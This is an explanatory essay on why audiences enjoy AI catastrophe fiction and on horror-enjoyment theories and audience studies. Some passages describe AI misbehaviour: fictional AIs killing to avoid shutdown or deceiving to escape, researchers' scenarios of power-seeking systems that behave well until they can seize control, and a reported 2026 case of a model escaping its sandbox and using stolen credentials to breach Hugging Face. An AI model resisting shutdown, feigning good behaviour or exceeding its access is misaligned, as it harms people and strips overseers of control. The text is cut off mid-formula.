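# Why audiences enjoy stories of AI catastrophe, and what those stories do to beliefs about AI risk

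## What AI catastrophe stories are and which questions they raise

Stories of AI catastrophe are films, novels, plays and series in which human-made machines kill people, enslave them or run the world without them. Most of the plots center on an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans, a possibility that some researchers also take seriously. Writers have explored the idea for about 150 years, and audiences still pay for it. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED counts six films, a television series, two web series and many games so far in the *Terminator* franchise, which is about a war against machines.

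For most of that time, few people needed to ask whether the stories were accurate. Now AI systems write software and break into computers, and governments are arguing over how dangerous they may become, so the appeal of these films, unlike that of vampire films, raises three questions. Why do people enjoy watching humanity lose? Do the films change what viewers expect of real AI? Do images of robot armies draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing?

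### The machines, from 1872 to 2026

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed their machines as a precaution, because a professor persuaded them that machines evolve as animals do, only far faster, and would become their masters. In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill nearly all of humanity, then discover that the formula for making more robots is gone too. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) has a single robot, the double of a young woman the workers trust, which goads them into wrecking the machinery that keeps their homes from flooding.

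Computers took over the role from mechanical people in the 1960s. HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reads the astronauts' lips, learns that they mean to disconnect it and kills all but one of the crew. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) extended the threat to the whole world. In the film, which Keith Roysdon retells in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), the United States gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear arsenal so that emotion and bad judgement cannot start a war. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it and tries to secure world peace by subjugating humanity.

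In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet starts a nuclear war, then sends cyborgs back in time to kill the people who will resist it. The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have already defeated humanity, and they farm humans as batteries while keeping them quiet with a simulated world. The threat in *Ex Machina* (2014) is a single robot with a woman's face, Ava, which charms a young programmer into helping it escape, kills its maker and leaves the programmer locked in the house. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity seizes nuclear missiles country by country. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future goes to a Los Angeles diner to recruit its customers to fight a rogue AI.

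Many AI catastrophe plots involve nuclear weapons. Since *Colossus*, much of the genre has consisted of nuclear war films in which an AI controls the weapons. The genre has always been closely related to other disaster stories, the oldest of which is the plague story. In *Why Do Writers Write About the End of the World?*, Lynskey identifies Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), about a lethal pandemic, as the first secular novel about the death of the human race. He recalls that reviewers found the idea absurd and obscene, and that one accused Shelley of "a diseased imagination". By the end of the century taste had changed, and H. G. Wells had a hit with *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians destroy much of southern England. Lynskey lists homicidal AI alongside asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and zombies.

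AI catastrophe stories are grouped with stories about asteroids and zombies, but the threats differ. Skynet has a strategy and was built by people, whereas an asteroid has no plans and a zombie has almost none. These differences matter for the evidence as well as the drama, because psychologists have studied horror and zombie films far more than films about AI, and their findings may not apply to AI films.

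Not all fiction about AI is about catastrophe. Isaac Asimov gave his robots Three Laws that forbid them to hurt people. Commander Data in *Star Trek*, R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the robots of *Interstellar* are loyal crew members, and in Iain Banks's Culture novels humans live very comfortably alongside machines much cleverer than they are. Some films show AI as both dangerous and benign. The hero of *WALL-E* (2008) is a lovable robot and the villain is a ship's autopilot, which ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a film guide by two Associated Press critics, likens to HAL. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly launches a real war because it cannot tell one from a game, then works out that nobody can win and stops. So a person who watches a lot of science fiction has not necessarily seen many stories of AI catastrophe, which matters when a survey asks only about science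 fiction.

### How the film plots differ from researchers' scenarios

In the standard plot, a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers, fights them for years with an army of robots and loses to a small band of heroes. Even films that begin after humanity's defeat tend to return to this plot. Staniforth (2026), in *5 Great Movies Where An Evil AI Successfully Destroys The World*, includes *The Matrix* but notes that by the third film Neo breaks through the smog and sees sunlight.

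Researchers who worry about AI takeover mostly have a different scenario in mind from the one in films. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, finds three misconceptions in the film version: that the danger comes from consciousness, from evil and from robots. Consciousness doesn't matter, since a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. The worry is competence rather than evil. A superintelligent system would be very good at reaching its goals, and people are in trouble if those goals differ from theirs. A system doesn't need a robot body either, because with an internet connection it can move money, persuade people and design weapons.

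An AI system with a harmless-sounding goal could still hurt people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and energy, and almost none can be reached by a system that has been switched off. A capable planner therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal. This could bring it into conflict with humans, who use the same resources and control the off switch. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

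That is the short version. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the worry into six premises, each assuming the ones before it, and puts a probability on every step:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would gain them: 65%.
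2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways turns out to be much harder than building ones that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway: 40%.
4. Some of the deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

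Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith's figures date from 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised the total to above 10%. People dispute every number, but none of the six premises involves hatred, self-awareness or a robot body.

The pace also differs. A system far more capable than its opponents has no reason to begin a war it might lose, so the fast version of the scenario involves little or no fighting. The system behaves well until it can win, and then takes control. In the slow version, people hand over one job after another in companies, hospitals and armies until they could not take control back if they tried. Neither version would suit an action film. Researchers also don't generally expect a moment like the one at 2:14 a.m. when Skynet becomes self-aware. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of its most worried senior figures, told National Geographic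 that machine intelligence will keep developing unevenly, without crossing the kind of threshold seen in science fiction.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though, and the usual complaint that *The Terminator* is about an evil computer is not really fair. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* cites the characters' dialogue. In the first film, Skynet has orders to deal with threats and concludes that all humans are threats. In the second, it strikes after its operators panic and try to shut it down. It is preserving itself to carry out a task, which is fairly close to the researchers' account. *Colossus* is closer still, since the computer does precisely the job it was given. The films are wrong mainly about what happens next. Anyone who took them literally would wrongly expect to see the enemy coming and to get a second chance after losing the first battle.

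### Existential risk and immediate harms

Carlsmith's last premise uses the technical term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments and economies, that would count even if everyone alive kept their home and their health. In the Terminator films, Skynet kills three billion people, which would be the worst event in history, but the story has no existential catastrophe if the survivors win and rebuild. *Colossus* has a far smaller death toll, but it arguably does depict an existential catastrophe because it ends with the machine in charge for good.

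Immediate harms are those that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. In a typical case, a fraudster phones someone, uses a cloned voice to pose as their daughter, and asks for money. People can see why this is wrong without a theory of superintelligence, and the victims can be counted.

Some events belong under both headings. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it, and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, report that researchers who had long warned of an existential threat took it as vindication, while others drew the more ordinary lesson that computer defences need work. The harm itself was immediate, and nobody died. What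 people disagreed about was what it was evidence of. (Whether attention to the larger danger costs the smaller ones attention is a separate dispute, with evidence of its own.)

### Film critics and the news in 2026

After the break-in, 22 July 2026 acquired the nickname "Skynet Day." Kellman and Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, say that Cameron's Skynet now looks more like a forecast than speculation, though they add that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. They doubt that Cameron meant it as a warning, since the idea reportedly came from a fever dream, but they regard Kathryn Bigelow's nuclear film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) as a deliberate one. ABC News, however, quotes Cameron as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

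By autumn the comparison had become routine. In October Staniforth opened a light-hearted list of films with jokes about AI agents going rogue on government websites, then said science fiction had been showing for decades how AI could wipe us out. In December Roysdon's essay in CrimeReads linked *Colossus* to the news of 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Some executives of the largest AI companies then echoed the warning and called for government oversight and a slower race. Roysdon writes that many people on social media brought up Skynet.

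These articles show that film writers now treat takeover films as relevant to the news, and that Skynet is the reference they expect every reader to recognize. The resemblance they point to is fairly weak, because a model that breaks out of a test and into a company's servers matches only the escape in the films' plot. A critic asked for five films about evil AI will also leave out films with kind robots. The main limitation is that only a handful of journalists wrote these articles, and they may or may not see the films as their readers do.

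Roysdon discusses one audience member, a fictional boy in *Colossus*. The boy appears for a few seconds as a crowd gathers to hear the computer announce humanity's future, wearing a T-shirt with the Colossus logo on it. Roysdon takes him for a fan of the plan, but he may just like the shirt.

### Enjoying, believing, ranking and acting

People can love *The Terminator* without thinking it could happen, think it could happen without worrying about it more than about fraud or unemployment, and worry about it that much without supporting the wrong laws. Those who argue about these films often infer each step from the one before without noticing, but each inference needs evidence.

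Enjoying a story means wanting to watch it and being glad afterward. Ticket sales and ratings measure only this enjoyment, not beliefs about AI risk. A viewer can see all six *Terminator* films and put the chance of a machine uprising at zero, while a researcher who is deeply worried about AI may find the same films unwatchable.

Believing the scenario likely means giving it a probability, preferably with a date, as Carlsmith does. It also matters which scenario people have in mind, because someone who tells a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity could be thinking of cyborgs, an engineered virus or nothing very definite.

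Ranking a risk means judging whether it is a bigger problem than other risks. How likely people think a risk is does not determine where they rank it, and their ranking does not show how likely they think it is. For example, two people may both accept a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The first multiplies it by eight billion lives, gets an expected loss of 400 million, and ranks AI first. The second ranks fraud first because it is certain, is happening this week and has known remedies. A survey in which people say they are "worried" about AI takeover therefore does not measure whether they are less worried about anything else.

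Acting means doing something that takes effort or money, such as voting on the issue, donating, changing jobs or writing a law. People often fail to act on risks they rank highly, but they do act on risks they have hardly thought about if someone makes acting easy.

Government action can occasionally be traced to a film. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was. They decided that it was not far-fetched at all, and early security safeguards for government computers followed, according to ABC News. The film prompted the question, but officials checked the answer before anyone changed a policy. They acted on the risk of a teenager getting into the Pentagon's network from a bedroom, but not on the risk of a computer starting a nuclear war on its own.

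## Theories of why frightening stories give pleasure

People usually avoid things that frighten them, yet they pay to see films made to frighten them. Philosophers call this the paradox of horror. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* (Martin, 2019), a review of research on horror films, reports that *It* (2017), about a murderous clown, cost $35 million to make and took $700 million. In 1757 David Hume was puzzled by a version of the paradox in the theatre, and called the enjoyment of a good tragedy "an unaccountable pleasure".

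The paradox consists of three conflicting claims: fear is unpleasant, people avoid what they expect to be unpleasant, and people seek out stories that they expect to frighten them. The simplest response is to deny that fear has to be unpleasant. Studt (2025), in *Enjoyably Horrifying*, argues that fear marks something as contrary to a person's interests, which is different from feeling bad, so a viewer who is safe can be truly afraid and enjoy it. A related idea is that arousal is pleasurable in itself, whatever happens in the story. Both may well be right, but neither explains much about horror in particular. Carroll (1990), in *The Philosophy of Horror*, points out that if people simply like strong emotions without risk, adventure stories, romances and melodramas should satisfy them just as well.

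Most of the fuller theories try to explain the appeal of tragedies and of stories about vampires or killers with knives. They may not fit a film about a computer as well, and Carroll's theory is hard to apply to one.

### Curiosity and relief

Carroll starts from Hume's remark that anyone who wants to move an audience with a piece of news should first hold it back until the listeners are impatient to hear it, as Iago does with Othello. The pleasure then comes from how the news is told, even when the news is dreadful.

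Carroll applies this to monsters, which he defines as beings that cannot exist according to science. Most horror plots are about proving that such a being does exist. The audience finds out first, then one character, then the character's sceptical colleagues, then the authorities. In Colin Wilson's novel *The Mind Parasites*, knowledge of the creatures passes from one scientist to a friend, then to a colleague, then to a select group (many of whom the parasites kill) and eventually to the President of the United States. Even then nobody knows what the parasites want or where they came from, so the reader keeps reading to find out.

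Carroll thinks the monster at the center of a horror plot fascinates people for the same reason it disgusts them. It crosses the lines by which people sort the world, such as those between living and dead or human and animal. Here he follows the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who linked disgust to things that cross such lines. On this view, audiences mostly put up with the fear and disgust for the sake of the fascination, and they can do so because nobody in the cinema has to deal with the creature. A horror film should then work best when it reveals its monster gradually.

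Contesi (2020), in *Carroll on the Emotion of Horror*, observes that robots blur the line between living and lifeless things but rarely disgust anyone, while spiders and pigs fit into ordinary categories and disgust many people. He prefers the view that disgust evolved to keep humans away from poisons and parasites. These examples seriously weaken Carroll's account of disgust, but not his account of curiosity. If viewers have no disgust to put up with, a robot film is simply easier to enjoy.

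The word "impossible" is a bigger problem for AI films. Carroll separates horror from disaster films because earthquakes and faulty wiring are possible, and he thinks people are curious about them in a different way. A computer that talks, plans and disobeys was well outside anyone's experience in 1968, but it isn't now. If the fascination depends on impossibility, stories of AI takeover should have become less fascinating as the machines became real. But the film critics who compared the news with Skynet in 2026 don't seem to have lost interest.

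The psychologist Dolf Zillmann located the pleasure in relief. His theory, excitation transfer, has four steps:

1. Viewers come to like a character, and a threat to that character distresses them.
2. The distress arouses the body: the heart speeds up and the palms sweat.
3. The threat ends. Viewers understand this at once, but their bodies take longer to calm down.
4. The leftover arousal feeds the new emotion, and what would have been mild relief becomes euphoria.

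Carroll thinks viewers put up with the bad feelings for the sake of other pleasures, whereas Zillmann thinks those feelings can add to the pleasure. Someone whose heart is racing when the hero escapes should be more pleased than someone who was calm. The theory therefore predicts, unusually, that the worse viewers feel during the film, the better they will feel at the end, provided that it ends well. If it doesn't, the leftover arousal intensifies their distress instead.

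Martin notes that very few studies have tested the theory. It also doesn't seem to explain why plenty of people appear to enjoy the middle of the film, before anyone has escaped. A defender can reply that horror films are full of small escapes, such as when a noise in the cupboard turns out to be the cat, and that each brings a little relief. That is plausible, but the pleasure would then depend on when the scares come and go, and a film with an hour of unbroken dread should give no pleasure until the dread ends.

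### Learning about danger

Threat simulation is the theory that frightening stories appeal because they let people rehearse danger safely. Humans and their ancestors were prey for millions of years, mostly for big cats, and those who were slow to notice an ambush left fewer descendants. An appetite for learning about danger at little risk would therefore have improved the chances of surviving and reproducing.

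*Surfing uncertainty with screams* (Miller, White and Scrivner, 2024) finds traces of this history in horror villains. Werewolves have claws and hunt in the shadows, and slasher killers creep up on people with something sharp. A chainsaw is a poor weapon for killing a group of teenagers because it is heavy, loud and can run out of fuel, but it has teeth and roars like a predator. An automatic rifle would kill more effectively but lacks that resemblance.

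Viewers also see the characters' mistakes, such as splitting up or going down to the unlit basement, without suffering the consequences. The theory implies that people will want stories about whatever threatens them at the time. Miller and colleagues cite *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, which became one of the ten most rented films in 2020.

These stories may teach the wrong lessons. Someone who rehearsed for an AI takeover by watching *Terminator* films would expect an enemy they could see. Miller and colleagues accept that adults pick up false facts from fiction along with true ones, but they think the habit is useful on the whole, and note that hunter-gatherers use stories to teach one another about plants, animals and social life. They may be right. An appetite for stories that evolved because stories were usually informative could persist despite any number of misleading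 films. But then no misleading film counts against the theory, which makes it hard to test.

If people enjoy takeover films partly because they are learning from them, as threat simulation theory suggests, then enjoying the films is hard to separate from believing them. Under Zillmann's theory the two are easy to separate, because a viewer can feel all of the relief without learning anything.

People differ a great deal in how much they want frightening stories. Psychologists measure morbid curiosity, the motivation to learn about dangerous or threatening things, as a personality trait. Mathias Clasen and Coltan Scrivner, who co-wrote *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, have used it to explain the popularity of true crime. Most murderers look like everybody else, so a documentary about one gives viewers some idea of what to look out for. True crime contains no impossible beings, which suggests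 that the curiosity about them that Carroll describes is at most part of a broader curiosity.

If morbid curiosity is a single trait, the same people should seek out horror films, true crime and news of disasters. Miller and colleagues also expect it to rise and then fall as people learn more about a danger, as curiosity generally does, so people who live with a danger every day may have little interest in a film about it. But the explanation can become circular, because people who say on a questionnaire that gruesome things interest them will probably watch gruesome things, and naming the interest does not explain it.

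Miller and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal of their own, about what happens from one moment to the next. It uses predictive processing, a theory on which the brain has a single task: to predict what the senses will deliver and to shrink the gap between the prediction and what arrives. The gap is called prediction error. On a literal reading the ideal place for such a brain would be a dark, empty room, where nothing surprising ever happens. But people get bored in dark rooms. Miller and colleagues therefore tie pleasure to how fast the error is falling, compared with how fast the brain expected it to fall:

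*feeling = actual rate of error reduction − expected rate of error reduction*

Reducing error faster than expected feels good, and reducing it more slowly is frustrating. Suppose someone moves to a new city, expects to need a month to learn their way around and manages it in a week. They will be pleased, even though they still get lost more often than they did at home. They made fewer errors in the old city but had little room to improve.

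People are therefore "slope-chasers", drawn to situations slightly beyond their abilities that are neither boring nor hopeless. Horror films are designed to provide such situations. When a character closes a bathroom cabinet, viewers expect the mirror to show the killer standing behind them, but sometimes it doesn't. In research on reward, signals are most arousing when a reward follows them half the time. The conventions of the genre, such as the capable young woman who outlives everyone else, keep the rest of the film fairly predictable.

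Viewers also learn that their own fear rises, peaks and fades, and that they can regulate it by breathing slowly or peeking between their fingers. Miller and colleagues think this may be why horror attracts some anxious people, since this fear, unlike their usual anxiety, has an obvious cause and can be stopped at will.

If this theory is right, enjoyment should peak at a moderate level of fear, and fans should need harder films as they gain experience. Both predictions are sensible, but a much vaguer theory could make them too. What distinguishes this theory is its formula, which is very hard to check. Researchers can record a viewer's heart rate, but they can't directly measure how quickly the viewer's brain expected its errors to fall, so anyone can claim afterwards that a popular film must have reduced those errors at the right rate.

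Threat simulation, morbid curiosity and predictive processing are compatible explanations. A person could have inherited an appetite for information about danger, have more of it than other people, and get pleasure from it whenever a mystery clears up sooner than expected. Agreement between the theories is weak evidence, though, because the same few researchers have worked on all of them.

### Distance from the danger

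All the theories so far assume that the viewer is safe. Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *The Distancing-Embracing model of the enjoyment of negative emotions in art reception*, make safety half of their explanation. They argue that negative emotions are useful to artists because they hold attention, feel intense and stay in the memory, which are effects most artists want. They consider happiness much less useful, and know of no novel that describes twenty years of happy marriage at length. In their view, fear is ordinary material for art, and a theory needs to explain how audiences can tolerate it.

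They divide the explanation in two. "Distancing" comes from knowing that the thing on the screen is art, that it represents something which isn't present, and that it is fiction. Viewers who know this also know that they are safe and can leave. That makes fear tolerable but gives nobody a reason to want it, so the second half, "embracing", lists five things that can turn it into pleasure:

- shifts between good and bad feelings, which prevent boredom
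- mixed emotions, such as being moved
- the beauty of the images, music or words
- the meaning that people find in the work
- knowledge of the genre, such as the expectation that a fairy tale will end happily

The model requires at least one ingredient from each half. It also implies that distance makes a bad feeling easier to enjoy without necessarily weakening it. In one experiment that Menninghaus and colleagues describe, people looked at photographs of disgusting things. Those who thought the pictures were art photography felt more positive than those who thought they were teaching material on hygiene, but the two groups were equally disgusted. This is good evidence that labels affect how people respond to disgusting photographs, but suspense in a cinema is a rather different case.

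Live disaster footage is a difficult case for the model. Menninghaus and colleagues acknowledge that people watch tsunamis, plane crashes and the attack on the Twin Towers with fascination, although the victims are real and the events may still be going on. Viewers are protected only by physical distance and whatever the screen leaves out. Perhaps that is enough, or perhaps fascination isn't the same as enjoyment. The model also has so many parts that a determined critic could use some pair of them to explain the appeal of almost any film. It would be more informative if it predicted that audiences would hate some well-made, frightening films.

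### HAL and the pod bay doors

A scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* makes the differences easier to see. The astronaut Dave Bowman has left the ship in a small pod to recover the body of his colleague Frank Poole, whom the ship's computer, HAL, has killed. He has forgotten his helmet. He asks HAL several times to open the pod bay doors before it answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." HAL calmly explains that it read the two men's lips and knows they planned to disconnect it, then ends the conversation. Bowman blows the pod's hatch, crosses a few feet of vacuum and gets in through the emergency airlock.

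On Carroll's account, the best part of the scene is the conversation, because the audience already knows that HAL read the astronauts' lips and now watches Bowman find out. This is the kind of staggered discovery Carroll describes. Someone high in morbid curiosity would also enjoy the conversation, but mostly for what it reveals about HAL's motives. The scene fits the true-crime version of that idea well, in which people want to know what a killer who seems normal is thinking. It fits the predator account much less well, because HAL lacks a predator's teeth and loud noises and never raises its voice. Under the threat simulation theory, the scene is at most a rehearsal that teaches people to take their helmet and perhaps not to let one system control all the doors.

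In Zillmann's account, the pleasure of the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where HAL refuses to let Bowman back into the ship comes at the end. HAL's silence and refusal build up arousal, and the pleasure arrives when air rushes into the airlock and Bowman can breathe. In the account of Miller and colleagues, viewers get some pleasure each time a question is resolved. They learn from HAL's answer whether the computer is broken or hostile, then wonder how Bowman will get in until he enters through the airlock. Viewers who have seen many films about rogue computers should get less pleasure from the first answer than audiences did in 1968. Menninghaus and colleagues could attribute the pleasure to the whole scene, including the polite voice delivering a murderous message, the tiny pod in front of the huge white ship, and viewers' knowledge that they are safe in the cinema.

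The theories predict different reactions if the scene is changed. If Bowman died outside, Zillmann's theory would predict a miserable audience, whereas Carroll's would predict little change, because the revelation has already happened. If the doors had jammed by accident, Zillmann's theory would predict little change, because Bowman would be in just as much danger and his escape would bring just as much relief. Carroll's would predict less enjoyment, because viewers would have no HAL to be curious about. If viewers believed they were watching a recording from a real spacecraft, they would lose some of the distance that makes the scene enjoyable, and most of them should like it less.

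Much of the audience for *2001* now knows what will happen, because the film is so famous and many people have seen it before. Theories built on curiosity or uncertainty seem to imply that this knowledge would spoil the scene. *The Paradox of Suspense*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the general problem that suspense seems to require uncertainty, yet fans who know the outcome say they still feel it. Miller and colleagues could answer that people returning to a film are learning about their own reactions. Menninghaus and colleagues could say that the film's beauty does not wear out. Continued enjoyment is harder for Carroll to explain, unless viewers can somehow set aside what they know while watching.

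### When the threat wins

Several well-known AI films, including *Colossus* and *Ex Machina*, end badly for the humans. Excitation transfer theory predicts that such endings should leave audiences unhappy, especially if the film is gripping, because the arousal can only intensify their distress. But Martin points to the success of *The Exorcist* and *The Omen*, in which the threat is still present at the end. He describes an experiment in which audiences preferred programs with resolved endings but still liked suspenseful ones without them, and other evidence that unresolved horror is just as enjoyable as resolved horror.

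Zillmann's defenders can reply that the small escapes along the way may provide enough relief to make up for a grim last scene. Zillmann also allowed for partial resolutions, in which the threat goes away without anyone getting what they deserve, though he expected these to satisfy people less. The best reply is that whether an ending is happy depends on whom the audience likes. Bartsch and Hartmann summarize a companion theory of Zillmann's, affective disposition theory, on which people enjoy a story most when good things happen to characters they like and bad things to characters they dislike. *Ex Machina* has a happy ending for a viewer who is on Ava's side, because that viewer has watched a prisoner escape.

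This reply is fair only if researchers find out whom viewers like before the film ends, because inferring it afterwards from whether they enjoyed the film would make the theory impossible to disprove. The reply also does little to explain why people enjoy *Colossus*, since few people apart from the boy in the T-shirt are on the computer's side.

Carroll's theory can explain the appeal of *Colossus*, because even a bleak answer satisfies curiosity. The audience wants to know whether anyone can stop the machine, and it learns that nobody can. Endings that explain nothing are a problem for the theory. In *The Blair Witch Project* (1999), three film students disappear in the woods and the audience never learns what took them. Carroll does say that a monster can fascinate people without a plot of discovery, but this film never shows a monster. *2001* is a milder case. It never fully explains why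 HAL went wrong, and people have argued about it ever since and apparently enjoyed doing so.

Miller and colleagues discuss *The Blair Witch Project* as a film for veteran horror viewers, who know the genre's rules so well that they need a film that breaks them. This explains why the film would leave veterans uncertain, but not why they would enjoy it. In the paper's theory, people enjoy uncertainty only while it is shrinking, and much of the uncertainty in this film never shrinks. The paper's better answer is probably that viewers are still learning how much ambiguity they can take.

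Miller and colleagues also suggest that people who already expect the worst may seek out horror because it confirms what they believe. They compare this with depression, in which a person who has concluded that nothing they do will help looks for evidence of it, finds some and becomes more convinced. They present this self-reinforcing loop as a possible danger that needs study. If it exists, someone who thinks an AI takeover is inevitable might find *Colossus* satisfying and come away more certain of it. But if a film can please people either by surprising them or by confirming what they expect, it is hard to think of an ending that would count against the theory.

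Menninghaus and colleagues' model explains the appeal of bleak endings more easily, partly because it has fewer requirements. A viewer who knows that killers in horror films tend to get up again will not feel cheated when one does. The search for meaning is also the only component of the model that can continue after the film ends, so people may come to like a bleak ending later.

Defenders of the threat simulation theory can argue that failures teach as much as successes. This holds for a character who goes down to the basement, because the viewer can resolve not to do the same. But by the end of *Colossus* no one has anything left to try, and the useful lesson comes near the beginning, when the Americans give the computer control of the missiles.

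## What measurements of audiences show about fear and enjoyment

To test the theories of horror, researchers need to really frighten people and measure both their fear and their enjoyment. Most laboratory studies have relied on short film clips, which tend to produce mild reactions, so some researchers have gone to places where people pay to be frightened.

### Inside haunted houses

In *Playing With Fear*, Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues (2020) studied 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, at a commercial haunted house. The attraction, in Vejle, Denmark, had nearly 50 rooms, where zombies and other monsters appeared suddenly or charged at people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*. The visitors wore heart-rate monitors, and cameras filmed them at the most frightening points. Afterwards, the visitors rated how frightening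 and how enjoyable each encounter had been.

The ratings formed an inverted U. Visitors got little enjoyment from encounters that barely frightened them, more from moderately frightening ones, and less again from the most frightening ones. The heart-rate results are more complicated, though they are often summed up the same way. Fright rose steadily with large swings in heart rate. Enjoyment was highest at a middle level of arousal, measured by small fluctuations in heart rate rather than by heart rate itself, and fell off on either side.

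The drop in enjoyment at high levels of fear is hard to reconcile with Zillmann's theory that leftover distress turns into euphoria, since the most frightened visitors should then have been the happiest after each scare. It fits the prediction of Miller and colleagues that moderate fear is the most enjoyable, though vaguer theories predict the same curve. The rise in enjoyment at low levels of fear may also have a simpler explanation. An unconvincing zombie is neither frightening nor much fun, so low ratings for both may mostly reflect how convincing the zombie was.

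Visitors can also adjust their own fear. Clasen, Andersen and Schjoedt of Aarhus University asked 280 haunted-house visitors to focus either on getting as frightened as possible or on keeping their fear down (*Adrenaline Junkies and White-Knucklers*, 2019). Those who sought fear reported more of it, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Perhaps one group felt more fear than the most enjoyable level and the other felt less, or perhaps satisfaction with an evening out depends on much more than fear.

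For *Pandora's Box*, a later American study, researchers from the California Institute of Technology sent 156 people in small groups through 17 rooms, where they faced mock suffocation, a speeding car and a firing squad. Wristbands recorded changes in their skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. Participants rated how much fear they expected before the visit and how much they had felt after it. More frequent spikes of arousal went with more fear, but the British Psychological Society points out that nobody asked participants how excited they were, although excitement also raises arousal. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the Danish curve.

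Excitement is an imperfect measure of enjoyment. Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024), in *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes*, treated the two as separate responses. They suggest that fear raises arousal, which people may experience as excitement and enjoy if they find that excitement desirable. On that account, a racing heart can show that a film is affecting someone without showing that they enjoy it.

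These haunted-house visitors had all chosen to be there, so the curve describes people who like being frightened enough to buy a ticket. For everybody else, the most enjoyable level of fear may be close to zero.

### Who seeks out horror

A survey can include some people who would not go to see horror. Clasen, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and Johnson (2018), in *Horror, Personality, and Threat Simulation*, questioned 1,070 Americans about horror films, books and games. Of these, 54.5% agreed that they tended to enjoy horror, 28.6% disagreed and the rest were neutral. About four in five had watched, read or played horror at least several times in the past year.

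The 54.5% is probably too high for the population as a whole. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the task's title said it was about the respondent's "relationship with horror media". People who hate horror had a reason to pick another task, although the description said that nobody needed to like horror to take part, and plenty of people who disliked it did.

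The survey also asked how frightening people like their horror to be:

| Preferred level of fright | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Not at all frightening | 3.9% |
| Mildly frightening | 17.2% |
| Moderately frightening | 37.7% |
| Highly frightening | 25.2% |
| Extremely frightening | 16.0% |

"Moderately" is the most popular answer, as the Danish curve would suggest, but about two in five people want more than that. Fear seems to be part of what people want, though the preferred amount varies a lot. Those who enjoyed horror most also tended to say it didn't scare them easily, so what they call "extremely frightening" may feel to them about as bad as "moderately frightening" feels to someone else.

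Clasen and colleagues used another question to test catharsis, the old idea that frightening stories purge people of fear. Only 5.6% said they were less scared than usual in the hours after using horror, while 52.2% said they were more scared. This is evidence against catharsis, at least over those few hours. For some people the fear lasts longer. Martin describes an analysis of 530 papers in which students wrote about their experiences of horror films: about 75% reported anxiety and 46% reported disturbed sleep. The assignment probably led students to recall the most frightening film they had ever seen, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of a typical one.

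Personality weakly predicted how much people enjoyed horror. On a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly, enjoyment of horror had a correlation of 0.28 with sensation seeking (the appetite for new and intense experiences) and 0.20 with intellect and imagination, which psychologists often call openness. Men liked horror slightly more than women did, averaging 3.50 against 3.29 on a five-point scale. Younger and less educated people also liked it slightly more. When the researchers combined the best predictors of being a horror enthusiast, these accounted for only about 7% of the differences between people.

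One of the weaker results is the most relevant to films about AI. People with stronger paranormal beliefs tended to prefer supernatural horror, and Clasen and colleagues infer that people seek out threats they find plausible. If so, people who think an AI takeover is possible should be especially drawn to films about one, which is roughly the opposite of what Carroll's emphasis on impossible monsters would suggest. But the correlation was only 0.12, so belief accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in preference. The preference might also come first, if watching many ghost films makes ghosts seem more plausible.

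### Measuring how vulnerable the hero is

Surveys and haunted houses reveal something about audiences but not which features of a story frighten them. Dubourg and Scrivner, in *Vulnerability and the computational logic of fear*, published online in December 2025, propose that the main feature is a mismatch in strength. Animals judge whether an opponent could hurt them and whether they could fight back or escape. A story should be frightening, on this view, when viewers make the same judgement on behalf of a hero who is badly outmatched. The researchers turned this into a number, the Protagonist Vulnerability Index:

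*index = (antagonist's strength ÷ protagonist's strength) × environmental hostility × threat presence*

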